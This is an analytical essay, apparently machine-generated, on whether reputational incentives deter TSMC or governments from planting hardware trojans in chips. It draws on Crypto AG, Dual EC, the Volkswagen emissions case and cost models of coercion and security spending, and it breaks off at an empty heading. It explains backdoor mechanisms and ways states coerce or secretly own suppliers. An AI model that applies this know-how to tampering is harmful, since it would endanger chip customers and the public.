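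McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, reply that a government with political aims can still weigh what it would lose. China's leaders want to take Taiwan, but they also want economic growth, stability at home and international prestige, and they have tolerated the present situation for decades. *Broken Nest* quotes a 1975 conversation in which Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't take Taiwan even if the Americans handed it over, because it was "not wantable". This shows that a Chinese leader could put off unification, but Mao's China was poor and militarily weak, so he gave up little by waiting.

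McKinney and Harris propose making Taiwan unwantable again. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, and the United States would help the engineers escape. China's high-tech industry would then run short of chips during the war. They cite Sweden's Second World War threat to wreck its own iron mines if Germany attacked.

They acknowledge that it would be hard to make China believe the threat. Once an invasion had begun, blowing up the country's most valuable industry would badly hurt Taiwanese people and wouldn't undo the invasion. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* in The National Interest also objects that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, and favors threatening China with a chip embargo instead. Customers who learned that their main supplier had prepared its factories for demolition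 would probably look harder for another one, which would weaken Taiwan's other source of protection.

### Would the United States fight for chips?

American motives for protecting Taiwan are disputed too. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) called the silicon shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, and Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. But chips could have become an additional reason. In December 2021, a senior Pentagon official told the US Senate that semiconductors were a key reason Taiwan's security was so important to the United States. Domino Theory reports that the US government notified Congress of at least 41 arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about a TSMC factory in Arizona began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the decade before. Growing Chinese military pressure could explain that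 increase just as well.

Lyle Goldstein (2026) objects on different grounds in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, arguing that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify going to war with a nuclear-armed China. He worries that the shield might work, and that TSMC's investments in America may come to look like "a large bribe" for US protection. If American voters agreed with him, Taiwan's chips would give it little protection, however good they were.

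Each of these objections, if correct, also weakens the argument about tampering. If the United States would defend Taiwan anyway, or wouldn't defend it for the sake of chips, then a scandal at TSMC would do less harm to Taiwan's security. But restraint depends on what people in Taiwan believe, and they disagree. Lai and Lin speak as if the chips matter a great deal, the economy ministry has been more cautious, and Domino Theory describes the public as split.

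### The factories in Arizona

On 16 July 2026, TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. It had originally promised $65 billion and had added $100 billion in March 2025, so the total is now $265 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the new money will pay for four more facilities, which makes 12 for advanced chips and packaging. (How much pressure Washington applied is a separate matter.)

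Taiwan's government responded the same day by saying it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Similarly, President Lee Teng-hui restricted high-tech investment in China in the late 1990s, and in 2022 TSMC was still not allowed to build its most advanced factories there.

Critics in Taiwan fear that moving too much chipmaking abroad will remove America's reason to protect the island. Goldstein fears the reverse, that the Arizona plants will tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. Who is right depends largely on how much the plants continue to rely on Taiwan. When Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025, chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so a war would have cut off their supply too. The new packaging facilities should end that dependence.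 If TSMC's research stays in Taiwan, the Arizona plants will still need Taiwanese engineers for each new generation of chips, but they could keep making the current generation without them.

The large American factories also separate TSMC's interests from Taiwan's. Suppose investigators traced a trojan to a corrupt employee in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. Customers might insist that TSMC make their chips in Arizona from then on. TSMC would have higher costs but would keep most of its orders, while Taiwan would lose much of the dependence that supposedly protects it. The original chain of premises, in which Taiwan loses its shield because TSMC collapses, leaves out this possibility.

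That wouldn't happen quickly, because the Arizona plants can't yet make nearly enough chips. Moving production might not make the chips safer either. If TSMC still prepared customers' layout files in Taiwan, a trojan inserted at that stage would also be in the chips made in America.

### Other Taiwanese chip companies

A scandal at TSMC could also damage Taiwanese companies that had done nothing wrong, such as UMC, another large foundry, MediaTek, which designs chips, and ASE, which packages and tests them. In 2006, TSMC and UMC together did 67% of the world's foundry work, and Taiwan ranked first in assembly and testing, with 30% of the market, and second in design, with 20%.

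The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) studies how one group member's behaviour affects what people expect of the others. Tirole's 1993 working paper explains that a collective reputation matters only when outsiders see part of what each member has done. Outsiders who saw everything would judge each member separately, and members whose conduct was never seen would have no reason to behave well. Customers of Taiwanese foundries have this partial view, because they know each company's delivery record but can't fully inspect its advanced chips.

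In Tirole's model, a customer meets a supplier and offers it one of two tasks. Cheating does more harm in the more valuable task. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat if the immediate gain is worth more to them than their reputation. The customer may learn that a supplier has cheated before, but often doesn't, so it also considers how common cheating is in the supplier's group.

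Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer can order either a sensitive processor or a simple chip from UMC. An honest processor is worth 10 to the customer and a doctored one −20. For the simple chip, the values are 4 and 2. If q is the chance that UMC cheats, the processor is the better order when

10(1 − q) − 20q > 4(1 − q) + 2q

which is true if q is below about 21%. If a doctored processor would do much more harm, say −600, the limit falls to about 1%. So a customer with military systems or large data centres might stop ordering its most sensitive chips after even a small increase in suspicion, and go on buying simple ones.

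Tirole also found that a bad reputation can outlast its cause. Suppose that a temporary temptation makes many members of a group cheat. Their tainted records leave them with less to lose, so they keep cheating. Customers become suspicious of everyone, including newcomers. Since newcomers get little credit for honesty, they cheat as well, and the group can stay corrupt long after the temptation has gone. A scandal at TSMC seems unlikely to make UMC start planting trojans, but customers' suspicion would reduce UMC's future profit, and therefore its reputational bond.

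In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests, rather like a trojan that stays inactive during testing. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the scandal led buyers to value other German carmakers' cars at $2,057 less on average, and reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. Both figures rely on an estimate of what would have happened without the scandal, so they depend on how well the comparison with other carmakers works. But they suggest that customers severely punish other companies from the guilty company's country.

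Nationality should matter less to chip buyers than to car buyers, because chip buyers are professionals who know their suppliers much better. They also can't leave TSMC as easily as someone can buy a Lexus instead of a BMW. But UMC mostly makes older generations of chips, which are easier to move to another foundry, so customers could punish UMC faster than TSMC, even though UMC would be innocent.

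The damage would also depend on who was responsible. If one dishonest engineer at TSMC had done it, customers would have little new reason to distrust UMC. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited engineers across Taiwan's chip industry, customers would have reason to worry about every company there. A trojan ordered by Taiwan's government would hurt the other companies most, because the government has power over all of them.

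### Taiwan's government as a possible tamperer

Taiwan's government might have its own reasons to want a trojan, although the reputational argument treats Taiwan as a victim of any scandal. The government would be in a good position to ask for one because it was TSMC's main shareholder at its founding, still owns about 6% of the company, and has legal authority over most of its factories and employees.

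China is the most plausible target for tampering. A hidden kill switch in chips that TSMC sold to Chinese customers might disable equipment during an invasion, but Mark Liu said in 2022 that TSMC supplied only China's consumer market, not its military. Unless such chips had ended up in weapons, a kill switch would mostly disable phones and household electronics. Export controls have also limited the number of advanced chips that Taiwan could tamper with.

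A kill switch would also do little to deter an invasion. China can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about, and if Taiwan announced the switch, customers everywhere would wonder whether their own chips had one. An open threat to destroy the factories at least wouldn't raise doubts about chips that customers already own.

Tampering with American chips makes even less sense for Taiwan's government than for TSMC. A trojan in military chips could weaken the forces that might come to Taiwan's aid, even if the government only wanted to spy on its most important ally or have some hold over it. If the Americans found it, they could immediately stop selling arms or sharing intelligence. The deterrent on the government is stronger in this respect than the one on TSMC, because the Americans would have to wait for Intel or Samsung to build factories before they could replace the company.

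Taiwan is also a democracy with a free press and opposition parties, so a secret programme would run some risk of exposure. This is only moderately reassuring, since the United States is a democracy too, and the NSA tampered with Cisco's equipment for years before documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed it.

### When war looks certain

A reputation is worth protecting only if it will be useful later. Economists call this the end-of-game problem. If two companies know that a deal is their last, neither loses future business by cheating. Tirole's working paper mentions similar "transient agents" who cheat because they won't be around to suffer for it. If invasion looked certain, Taiwan's government might be in that position.

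The effect on TSMC is easier to calculate. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about TSMC's profit, discovery and blame, with a loss of 10% of profit for three years after exposure and 50% after that. It varies only the annual chance that a war ends the business for good.

| Chance of war each year | Present value of future profit | Expected loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $807 billion | $26 billion |
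| 5% | $511 billion | $15 billion |
| 50% | $67 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 90% | $8 billion | $0.06 billion |

A higher chance of war weakens the deterrent faster than it reduces the value of the business. Raising that chance from zero to 50% reduces the value of future profit by a factor of 12, but it reduces the expected loss from customers leaving by a factor of about 35. Customers need years to leave, and a company that expects a war soon probably doesn't have that long.

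The government's losses can't be measured in dollars, but some of the same reasoning applies. If the government thought Taiwan would fall no matter what it did, it would have less reason to preserve the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips into the 2030s.

In practice the problem is probably smaller than this suggests. An advanced chip takes months to make, and then somebody has to build it into a computer and deliver it. A government that waited until invasion was certain would be too late. It would have to plant the trojan while war was only a possibility, when it would still have a lot to lose. A long, slow rise in the risk of war would be more dangerous, because the government would have time to prepare while it had less and less to protect.

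A government facing invasion would also need foreign help more than ever, so that would be a terrible time to betray an ally. It would need engineers to do the tampering, and many of them would be hoping for jobs abroad if Taiwan fell, perhaps under an evacuation plan like the one McKinney and Harris propose. Those engineers would have their own reputations to protect. These reasons apply much less to chips for China, which would be the most likely place for Taiwan's government to plant a trojan if it ever did.

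### A captured foundry

China might also try to take the factories by force and run them itself. Mark Liu told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". According to Data Center Dynamics, he argued that the factories need materials, chemicals, spare parts and software support from Europe, Japan and the United States in real time, so an invader would soon have machines it couldn't operate.

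Liu had an interest in making his company look useless to an invader, but other evidence supports him. Making advanced chips takes hundreds of materials, more than 50 types of equipment and thousands of suppliers, many of them in countries that would probably impose sanctions. The factories might also be destroyed in the fighting, since TSMC's headquarters and the plants around it are 12 km from the coast. If Liu is right, the threat to blow up the factories adds fairly little, because China would lose most of their output even without it.

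But his argument doesn't rebut Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's concern that China might attack to deprive the United States of chips. A factory that nobody can run would serve that purpose as well as a captured one.

Seizing TSMC would be a poor way to get trojans into Western computers. Everyone would know that the Chinese military controlled the factories, and Nvidia wouldn't send them its next design. Chips that were unfinished at the time of the seizure, and perhaps some that had just left the factory, would be suspect too. But China might also capture TSMC's computers, which hold the layout files of chips already used in data centres around the world. It couldn't change those chips, but it could study the files for weaknesses that the chips' designers had missed.

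## States that can pressure, pay or own a supplier

A government that wants altered chips could get them without capturing TSMC's factories, by threatening the company, paying it, or secretly buying a business that its customers trust. Some managers would then know about the tampering. The reputational argument is that they would refuse to take part because exposure would be too damaging, but a state may be able to threaten them with something worse.

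### Threats and the risk of exposure

Suppose that a state threatens to impose a cost C on a foundry unless it plants a trojan. Avoiding C is then what the foundry gains by tampering, so complying is cheaper than refusing when C exceeds the expected loss from exposure:

C > p × b × s × V

In the example of a foundry that makes $60 billion a year and faces a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from tampering is $24 billion, so threatening a larger loss is enough to make it cooperate. Payments count in the same way, so a state could instead threaten a $15 billion loss and offer $10 billion, for a total of $25 billion.

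A state can also reduce the supplier's expected loss by making discovery less likely, which an ordinary criminal usually can't do. It can classify the operation, forbid everyone involved from talking, and steer its own investigators away. If these steps cut the chance of discovery to 1%, a threatened loss of $2.4 billion is enough to coerce the supplier.

In 2008, Yahoo fought in a closed court against a US government demand for its users' messages. The government asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. At that rate, the total would have passed $24 billion in the fourteenth week. Yahoo complied, and the public didn't learn of the threatened fine until 2014. The government wanted data rather than a change to a product, but the case shows that a democratic government can secretly threaten a company with ruin.

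The formula assumes that the state will carry out its threat. If the foundry sees only a 10% chance of that, the threat has to be ten times as large. The foundry could also publish the demand, which would cause a scandal for the state and leave it without a trojan.

Giving in once also invites more demands. If a foundry plants five trojans, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found is about 41%, and the expected loss rises from $24 billion to $98 billion. Complying also gives the state proof of what the foundry did, which it can threaten to publish. If it did, p and b would both be 1, and the foundry would lose half of its $600 billion. The state would expose itself too, so it might never do this. But a foundry that thinks ahead still has a reason to refuse the first demand, even when the expected loss from complying looks small.

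### American and Chinese leverage

The United States has the most leverage over TSMC. Its export controls cover many goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC can't make advanced chips without machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Most of TSMC's customers design their chips with American software. Mark Liu argued that an invader couldn't run TSMC's factories without foreign parts and support. By the same reasoning, Washington could stop the factories by cutting off American parts and support.

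American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and the US government can tax what they import. In April 2025, President Trump said he had told TSMC it would pay a tax of up to 100% if it didn't build factories in the United States. The factories TSMC is now building in Arizona give the US government more leverage, because American courts have jurisdiction over the buildings and the people in them.

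China has less to threaten TSMC with. TSMC's factory in Nanjing makes older generations of chips and has around 3% of the company's capacity. TSMC committed nearly $6 billion to it and has already earned some of that back. The factory also needs American permission to import equipment, so China would be threatening to take a factory that Washington could also shut down.

The table compares some possible threats with TSMC's expected loss from exposure. On the earlier assumptions, with V at $807 billion, that loss is $32 billion if the chance of discovery is 10% and $3.2 billion if it is 1%.

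| Threat | Rough cost to TSMC | Enough at a 10% chance of discovery? | Enough at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: loss of all North American customers | $605 billion | Yes | Yes |
| US: a $1 billion fine | $1 billion | No | No |
| China: loss of all Chinese customers | $73 billion | Yes | Yes |
| China: seizure of the Nanjing factory | Up to $6 billion | No | Yes |

The largest threats are the least credible because carrying them out would also hurt the state that made them. If the United States cut TSMC off from its customers or its tools, Nvidia and Apple would have almost nothing to sell. China also needs TSMC's chips, and if Chinese customers stopped buying them, TSMC could sell much of the freed capacity to others, so it would lose far less than $73 billion. Smaller punishments, such as a tariff, a fine or a long licensing delay, are more plausible. Those might cost TSMC a few billion dollars,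 which would be enough to sway it only if the trojan were very unlikely to be discovered.

China can also threaten TSMC's employees and their relatives. In 2024, Taiwan's government said that police in Zhengzhou, China, had detained four Taiwanese employees of the iPhone assembler Foxconn in circumstances it called strange. TSMC has Taiwanese staff in Nanjing, and other employees have relatives in China or travel there. A manager would bear only a tiny part of TSMC's expected loss from exposure, and might risk much more than that to keep a brother out of prison. If the manager acted without the rest of management knowing, this would count as penetration rather than coercion.

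Buying control of TSMC is unrealistic because the company is worth more than a trillion dollars and Taiwan's government would block a hostile buyer. Smaller companies are easier to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* counts 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020. These cases show that Chinese investors have hidden their ownership of Taiwanese technology businesses, but they aren't evidence of plans to tamper, since illegal owners often want a company's engineers or technology.

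### Customers that TSMC has given up

American pressure has already changed whom TSMC sells to. In May 2020, the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence for chips that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designed and foreign foundries made with American tools. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and ended shipments in September. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

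In October 2024, researchers found a chip made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, had apparently ordered it. TSMC cut off Sophgo and informed the US government, and in November it told Chinese designers of AI chips that it would stop making their most advanced products. Reuters reported that the Department of Commerce had ordered the halt in a letter. In 2025 it reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei chip.

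In June 2026 Taiwan's government was considering much stricter controls on AI chip exports to China, to bring its rules closer to American ones, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). At the time, exporting such chips without permission wasn't a crime in Taiwan, although US rules already banned it. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that the plan now includes five-year prison terms for illegal AI server exports and follows a tariff deal with the United States. A Chinese government spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of recklessly pushing for economic decoupling, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports*. American pressure probably isn't the only reason for the plan, since Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced chips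 from a country that threatens to invade it.

### From refusing orders to altering chips

In all these cases TSMC lost some of its supply neutrality, but there is no sign that it altered anyone's chips. People could reasonably disagree about whether a company that gives in on supply neutrality would also give in on altering chips.

The Huawei case gives a rough idea of how much TSMC was willing to sacrifice. TSMC earned about $11 billion in 2019, which at a discount rate of 10% makes V about $112 billion. Giving up Huawei's 14% of that would have cost $16 billion. With the usual made-up values and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from planting a trojan would have been only $4.5 billion. If TSMC was prepared to lose $16 billion to avoid a conflict with Washington, the formula suggests that it would also have accepted an expected loss of $4.5 billion. TSMC actually lost much less,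 as it may have expected, because other customers quickly took Huawei's place, and its revenue grew by around 31% in 2020. But Washington still learned that TSMC would drop its second-largest customer on request.

The 2024 case is also a little worrying because the order came in a letter to a single company. Such a letter is quicker to issue than a public regulation, and outsiders may not hear of it unless somebody leaks it. TSMC therefore already has staff who receive and carry out confidential instructions from the US government.

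However, a demand to obey export rules differs from a demand to plant a trojan in ways that matter to a company's managers. Export rules are public law and bind TSMC's competitors too. TSMC deceived nobody by obeying them, so it had almost nothing to lose from exposure, and its American customers would have been alarmed if it hadn't complied. Planting a trojan would betray a customer and probably break the law in Taiwan and the United States. Export-control law lets the US government forbid a sale, but not order a secret change to a chip.

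Washington's threat would also be weaker if it were demanding a trojan. It can openly fine TSMC for breaking an export rule, but it would need a pretext to punish TSMC for refusing to plant a trojan, and TSMC could tell Nvidia the real reason. TSMC's loss of Huawei as a customer is therefore good evidence that the United States can make C large when its demand is legal and public, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the demand is secret and TSMC could embarrass Washington by revealing it.

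### Crypto AG

The history of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, shows what a state can do with a supplier it secretly owns. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes this history in detail, based partly on internal documents of the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer who had become rich by selling a cipher machine to the US Army in the Second World War. He later moved his business to Switzerland, because Sweden taxed him heavily and wouldn't let him sell to countries such as Egypt and Indonesia. By then he had an informal understanding with American codebreakers, which the CIA put in writing in 1960. Under the agreement, Hagelin would sell his secure machines only to approved countries, and the CIA would pay him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

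The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, and each took a half share. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' names, and the German company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on technology, agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Crypto AG's chief executives knew who owned it, but most employees did not.

The machines worked as customers expected. An electronic cipher machine produces a long stream of digits that looks random and combines it with the message, and the recipient's machine produces the same stream to recover the text. Peter Jenks of the NSA found a way to build a circuit whose output looked random but which the NSA could break. The NSA then designed ciphers of this kind for customers it wanted to spy on, and Crypto AG built them into its products. An outsider who intercepted a message still couldn't easily read it, so the weakness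 was hard to notice.

By about 1980, the NSA could read 96% of the messages it intercepted from these electronic machines, compared with about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80–90% of Iran's total. Crypto AG sold to more than 60 countries, and the secret purchase let the two agencies keep the company's existing customers, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. The NSA also gradually removed several NATO allies, including Italy, Spain and Belgium, from the list of countries that could have secure machines.

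Crypto AG's customers became suspicious several times. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina discovered that Britain and the United States had broken its codes. The company's chief mathematician flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were secure. The Argentines believed him and kept buying. Egypt switched to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, but Western intelligence controlled that company too.

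In March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, on charges that included spying. He knew nothing about the company's owners. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND provided $1 million for his release and withdrew partly because of the affair. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994. Bühler went to the press, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a long article that named an NSA mathematician who had visited the company. Crypto AG called the allegations pure invention and stayed in business for more than 20 years afterward.

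GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, found that from autumn 1993 the foreign intelligence service had reliable information about who owned Crypto AG. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who the owners were. The intelligence service told neither the government nor parliament what it knew. It wanted to read messages from the company's weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

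Journalists from Germany, Switzerland and the United States revealed the secret in February 2020, using selected passages from the agencies' own accounts of the operation. The old company had sold its business in 2018, so there was little left to punish. A Swedish entrepreneur had used the international part to set up a new company, Crypto International. The Swiss government suspended export licences for the successor companies, and in December 2020 a court left their applications frozen (Federal Administrative Court, *“Crypto Affair”: export licence applications to remain suspended*, 2020). Crypto International said it would have to lay off 83 of its 85 employees, and its owners blamed the government (Swissinfo, *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise*), while the CIA suffered no comparable loss. After prosecutors suspended their case, the government ordered officials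 to approve the exports if they met the usual requirements (Swissinfo, *Government calls for swift decision on Crypto export licences*).

The risk to Crypto AG's reputation did very little to restrain its owners. When the CIA bought out the BND in 1994, an appraiser valued the BND's half of the company at $17.1 million, implying about $34 million for the whole. Even if exposure had been certain and had ruined the company, the CIA would have lost no more than that in profit, and the intelligence was worth far more. A state that owns a supplier decides whether to risk the supplier's reputation, and may be willing to sacrifice it.

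The disclosures of the 1990s also show that customers may not act on good evidence. Crypto AG declined, but it had already stopped making a profit in 1987, and cheap encryption software later took much of its market. Many of its customers lacked the specialists to check a cipher themselves.

### Other suppliers that cooperated or refused

Western agencies tried to gain influence over every company that made cipher equipment, not only Crypto AG, according to BND sources quoted by Crypto Museum. They visited new companies and offered help with ciphers and export licences in return for products whose messages they could read. Klaus Timmann, who ran a small German manufacturer, agreed at once, but the BND still placed one of its own engineers in his company.

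The closest parallel to a foundry delivering something other than what the customer ordered is a case from the 1980s. Türkiye wanted to use Aroflex, a secure encryption machine that the Dutch company Philips made for NATO, for its diplomatic messages. The NSA, the Dutch intelligence service and Philips produced a special version for Türkiye that looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified version of a weaker machine inside. Philips did this although it was a large company with a valuable name and Türkiye was a NATO member.

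Gretag is the best counterexample. Its founder wanted nothing to do with the NSA and the CIA, and its later owner, the Swiss chemical company Ciba-Geigy, turned down their offers to buy it because the business was profitable. The agencies responded with smear campaigns to scare away Gretag's customers. Ciba-Geigy sold the business in 1991, when profits were falling and it had grown uncomfortable with such secretive work. This partly supports the reputational argument, since an honest, profitable business stayed out of the agencies' control for decades, and TSMC earns far more than Gretag ever did.

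American companies have faced similar accusations. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the random-number generator Dual EC the default in one of its products. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the encrypted messages.

Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it takes a secret number r, derives its output from r × Q, and derives its next internal state from r × P. Outsiders can't work out r from the output. But whoever chose the points could know a number e for which P = e × Q. Someone who knows e can recover r × Q from the output, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for a few missing digits, and multiply it by e to get r × P. That gives them the next state and therefore everything the generator will produce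 from then on.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but RSA kept Dual EC as the default until September 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. RSA denied ever knowingly weakening a product or signing a secret contract to do so. It may have trusted the NSA's advice, since the agency also helps protect American systems. Either way, $10 million is far less than the billions in the TSMC examples. Some speakers boycotted RSA's next conference, but the company survived, and its owner sold it for about $2 billion in 2020.

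Snowden's documents also described work with chipmakers. In September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on an NSA programme that spent around $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products. The New York Times wrote that the NSA got into some encryption chips, either by working with the manufacturers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. In another case, an American manufacturer agreed to add a backdoor to computer hardware that a foreign target had ordered. The published documents didn't identify the companies, and "working with manufacturers" could mean anything from a willing partnership to a legal order. Still, this is the strongest public evidence that companies have knowingly let a state tamper with hardware. The NSA's interception of Cisco's shipments doesn't show that Cisco knowingly allowed it.

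None of these reports mentions a foundry. An agency that can persuade a chip's designer to add a backdoor has little need to involve the foundry, which will manufacture the backdoor as part of the design. The United States, where Nvidia, Apple and AMD have their headquarters, would probably try persuading the designer first.

### The value of a neutral name

Countries bought cipher machines from Switzerland that they would never have bought from the CIA. GPDel explains that other states have little reason to expect a threat from a neutral country, and that foreign intelligence services may want to use Swiss companies as cover because those companies benefit from this image abroad. It also calls suppliers of encryption an attractive target for infiltration.

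A reputation for neutrality therefore has two opposite effects. It attracts customers, which raises V and gives an honest owner more to lose. But it also makes a trojan more valuable, because the customers who choose a neutral supplier are often the ones a foreign government most wants to reach. The second effect was much larger than the first for Crypto AG.

Neutrality didn't protect the Swiss either. Omnisec, another Swiss company, sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The Swiss authorities avoided weak machines from Crypto AG because they could inspect the equipment and influence its design. The GPDel thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. TSMC's customers design their own chips, unlike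 Crypto AG's customers, but they can't fully inspect the finished chips.

TSMC is not strictly neutral, and it has become less so since 2020 as it has cut off some Chinese customers. The United States has the most leverage over TSMC, but it now has less to gain from tampering with the company's chips because fewer of the advanced ones go to Chinese companies. China has the most to gain, since TSMC makes the processors in most American AI data centres. Because China has less leverage, it would do better to infiltrate TSMC than to seek its management's cooperation.

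### Location checks as an open demand

Governments can also publicly demand changes to chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to check the chips' location, so that smugglers can't take them to China unnoticed. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

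The bill allows several methods, including inspections, statements by the companies concerned, and location signals from the chip. In one version of the last method, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

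The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

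Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Department of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that this is too slow, and that owners could predict "periodic" inspections and hide smuggled chips beforehand. The final text of the defence bill should appear in December 2026.

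A location check would not violate manufacturing integrity, because Nvidia would design any new circuitry it needed and TSMC would manufacture it as ordered. The reputational formula hardly applies, because the feature would not be secret. Customers could read the law, examine the feature and decide whether to buy the chip. Some would probably refuse, and Chinese officials already suspected Nvidia's H20 of containing something similar. But customers would know only about the function the government had announced. They would still have to trust Nvidia and TSMC that the circuit did nothing else, or inspect the chip themselves.

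## States that get inside without consent

China wouldn't need TSMC's cooperation to tamper with chips if it could recruit an engineer or break into the right computer. TSMC's managers would have no chance to refuse, so their fear of losing Nvidia and Apple as customers could help only by making them spend more on security beforehand.

### How much security a foundry will pay for

A company that considers only its own money will keep adding security as long as another dollar of it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. Let z be what the foundry spends on security each year, A(z) the chance that an intruder plants a trojan that year, and L what the foundry would lose on average if one did. The foundry's total cost is

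z + A(z) × L

and this is lowest at the point where one more dollar of z reduces A(z) × L by exactly one dollar.

L is the expected loss from exposure, p × b × s × V. This example keeps the earlier assumptions of a 10% chance of discovery, an 80% chance of blame and future profit worth $807 billion. It sets s at only 5%, because most of SolarWinds' customers forgave it for an attack by outsiders, so L is about $3.2 billion. It also assumes that a trojan would do an average of $48 billion of damage to customers and the public, which nobody could recover from TSMC. Finally, it assumes that A(z) = 10% / (1 + z/$20 million), so the first $20 million a year halves the danger and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. These numbers are invented. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

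| Security spending | Chance of a trojan | TSMC's expected loss | Everyone else's expected loss | TSMC's total cost | Total cost to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 320 | 4,800 | 320 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 5% | 160 | 2,400 | 180 | 2,580 |
| 60 | 2.5% | 80 | 1,200 | 140 | 1,340 |
| 140 | 1.25% | 40 | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| 300 | 0.625% | 20 | 300 | 320 | 620 |

TSMC would stop spending at $60 million. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $300 million, and the chance of a trojan would be a quarter as high. The size of this gap depends on the numbers, but there is always a gap if others bear part of the harm and more spending would still reduce the danger.

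Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard version of this model in 2002, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. For two broad families of curves, they found that a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. TSMC spends 19% in the example. Later researchers found curves for which the best amount is more than 37%.

In the model, a foundry has the least financial reason to guard against the trojans its customers are least likely to notice, and a competent intelligence service would choose those. If the chance of discovery were 1% instead of 10%, L would be about $320 million, and TSMC would minimise its costs by spending only $5 million a year. Intruders would then succeed in about 8% of years. A foundry also takes a risk if it searches chips it has already shipped, because it might find a trojan that nobody else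 would have found and then have to tell its customers.

TSMC has other reasons to pay for security, though. If a competitor steals its manufacturing methods, TSMC bears most of the loss, and the monitoring that protects those methods may also catch someone tampering with a customer's layout file. Large customers can also require particular precautions in their contracts. TSMC therefore probably spends much more on security than the fear of trojans alone would justify. But some of that money buys protection poorly suited to stopping trojans. Monitoring designed to detect people who read too many documents may miss an authorised employee who makes one small change to a file he edits every day.

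### The Tokyo Electron case

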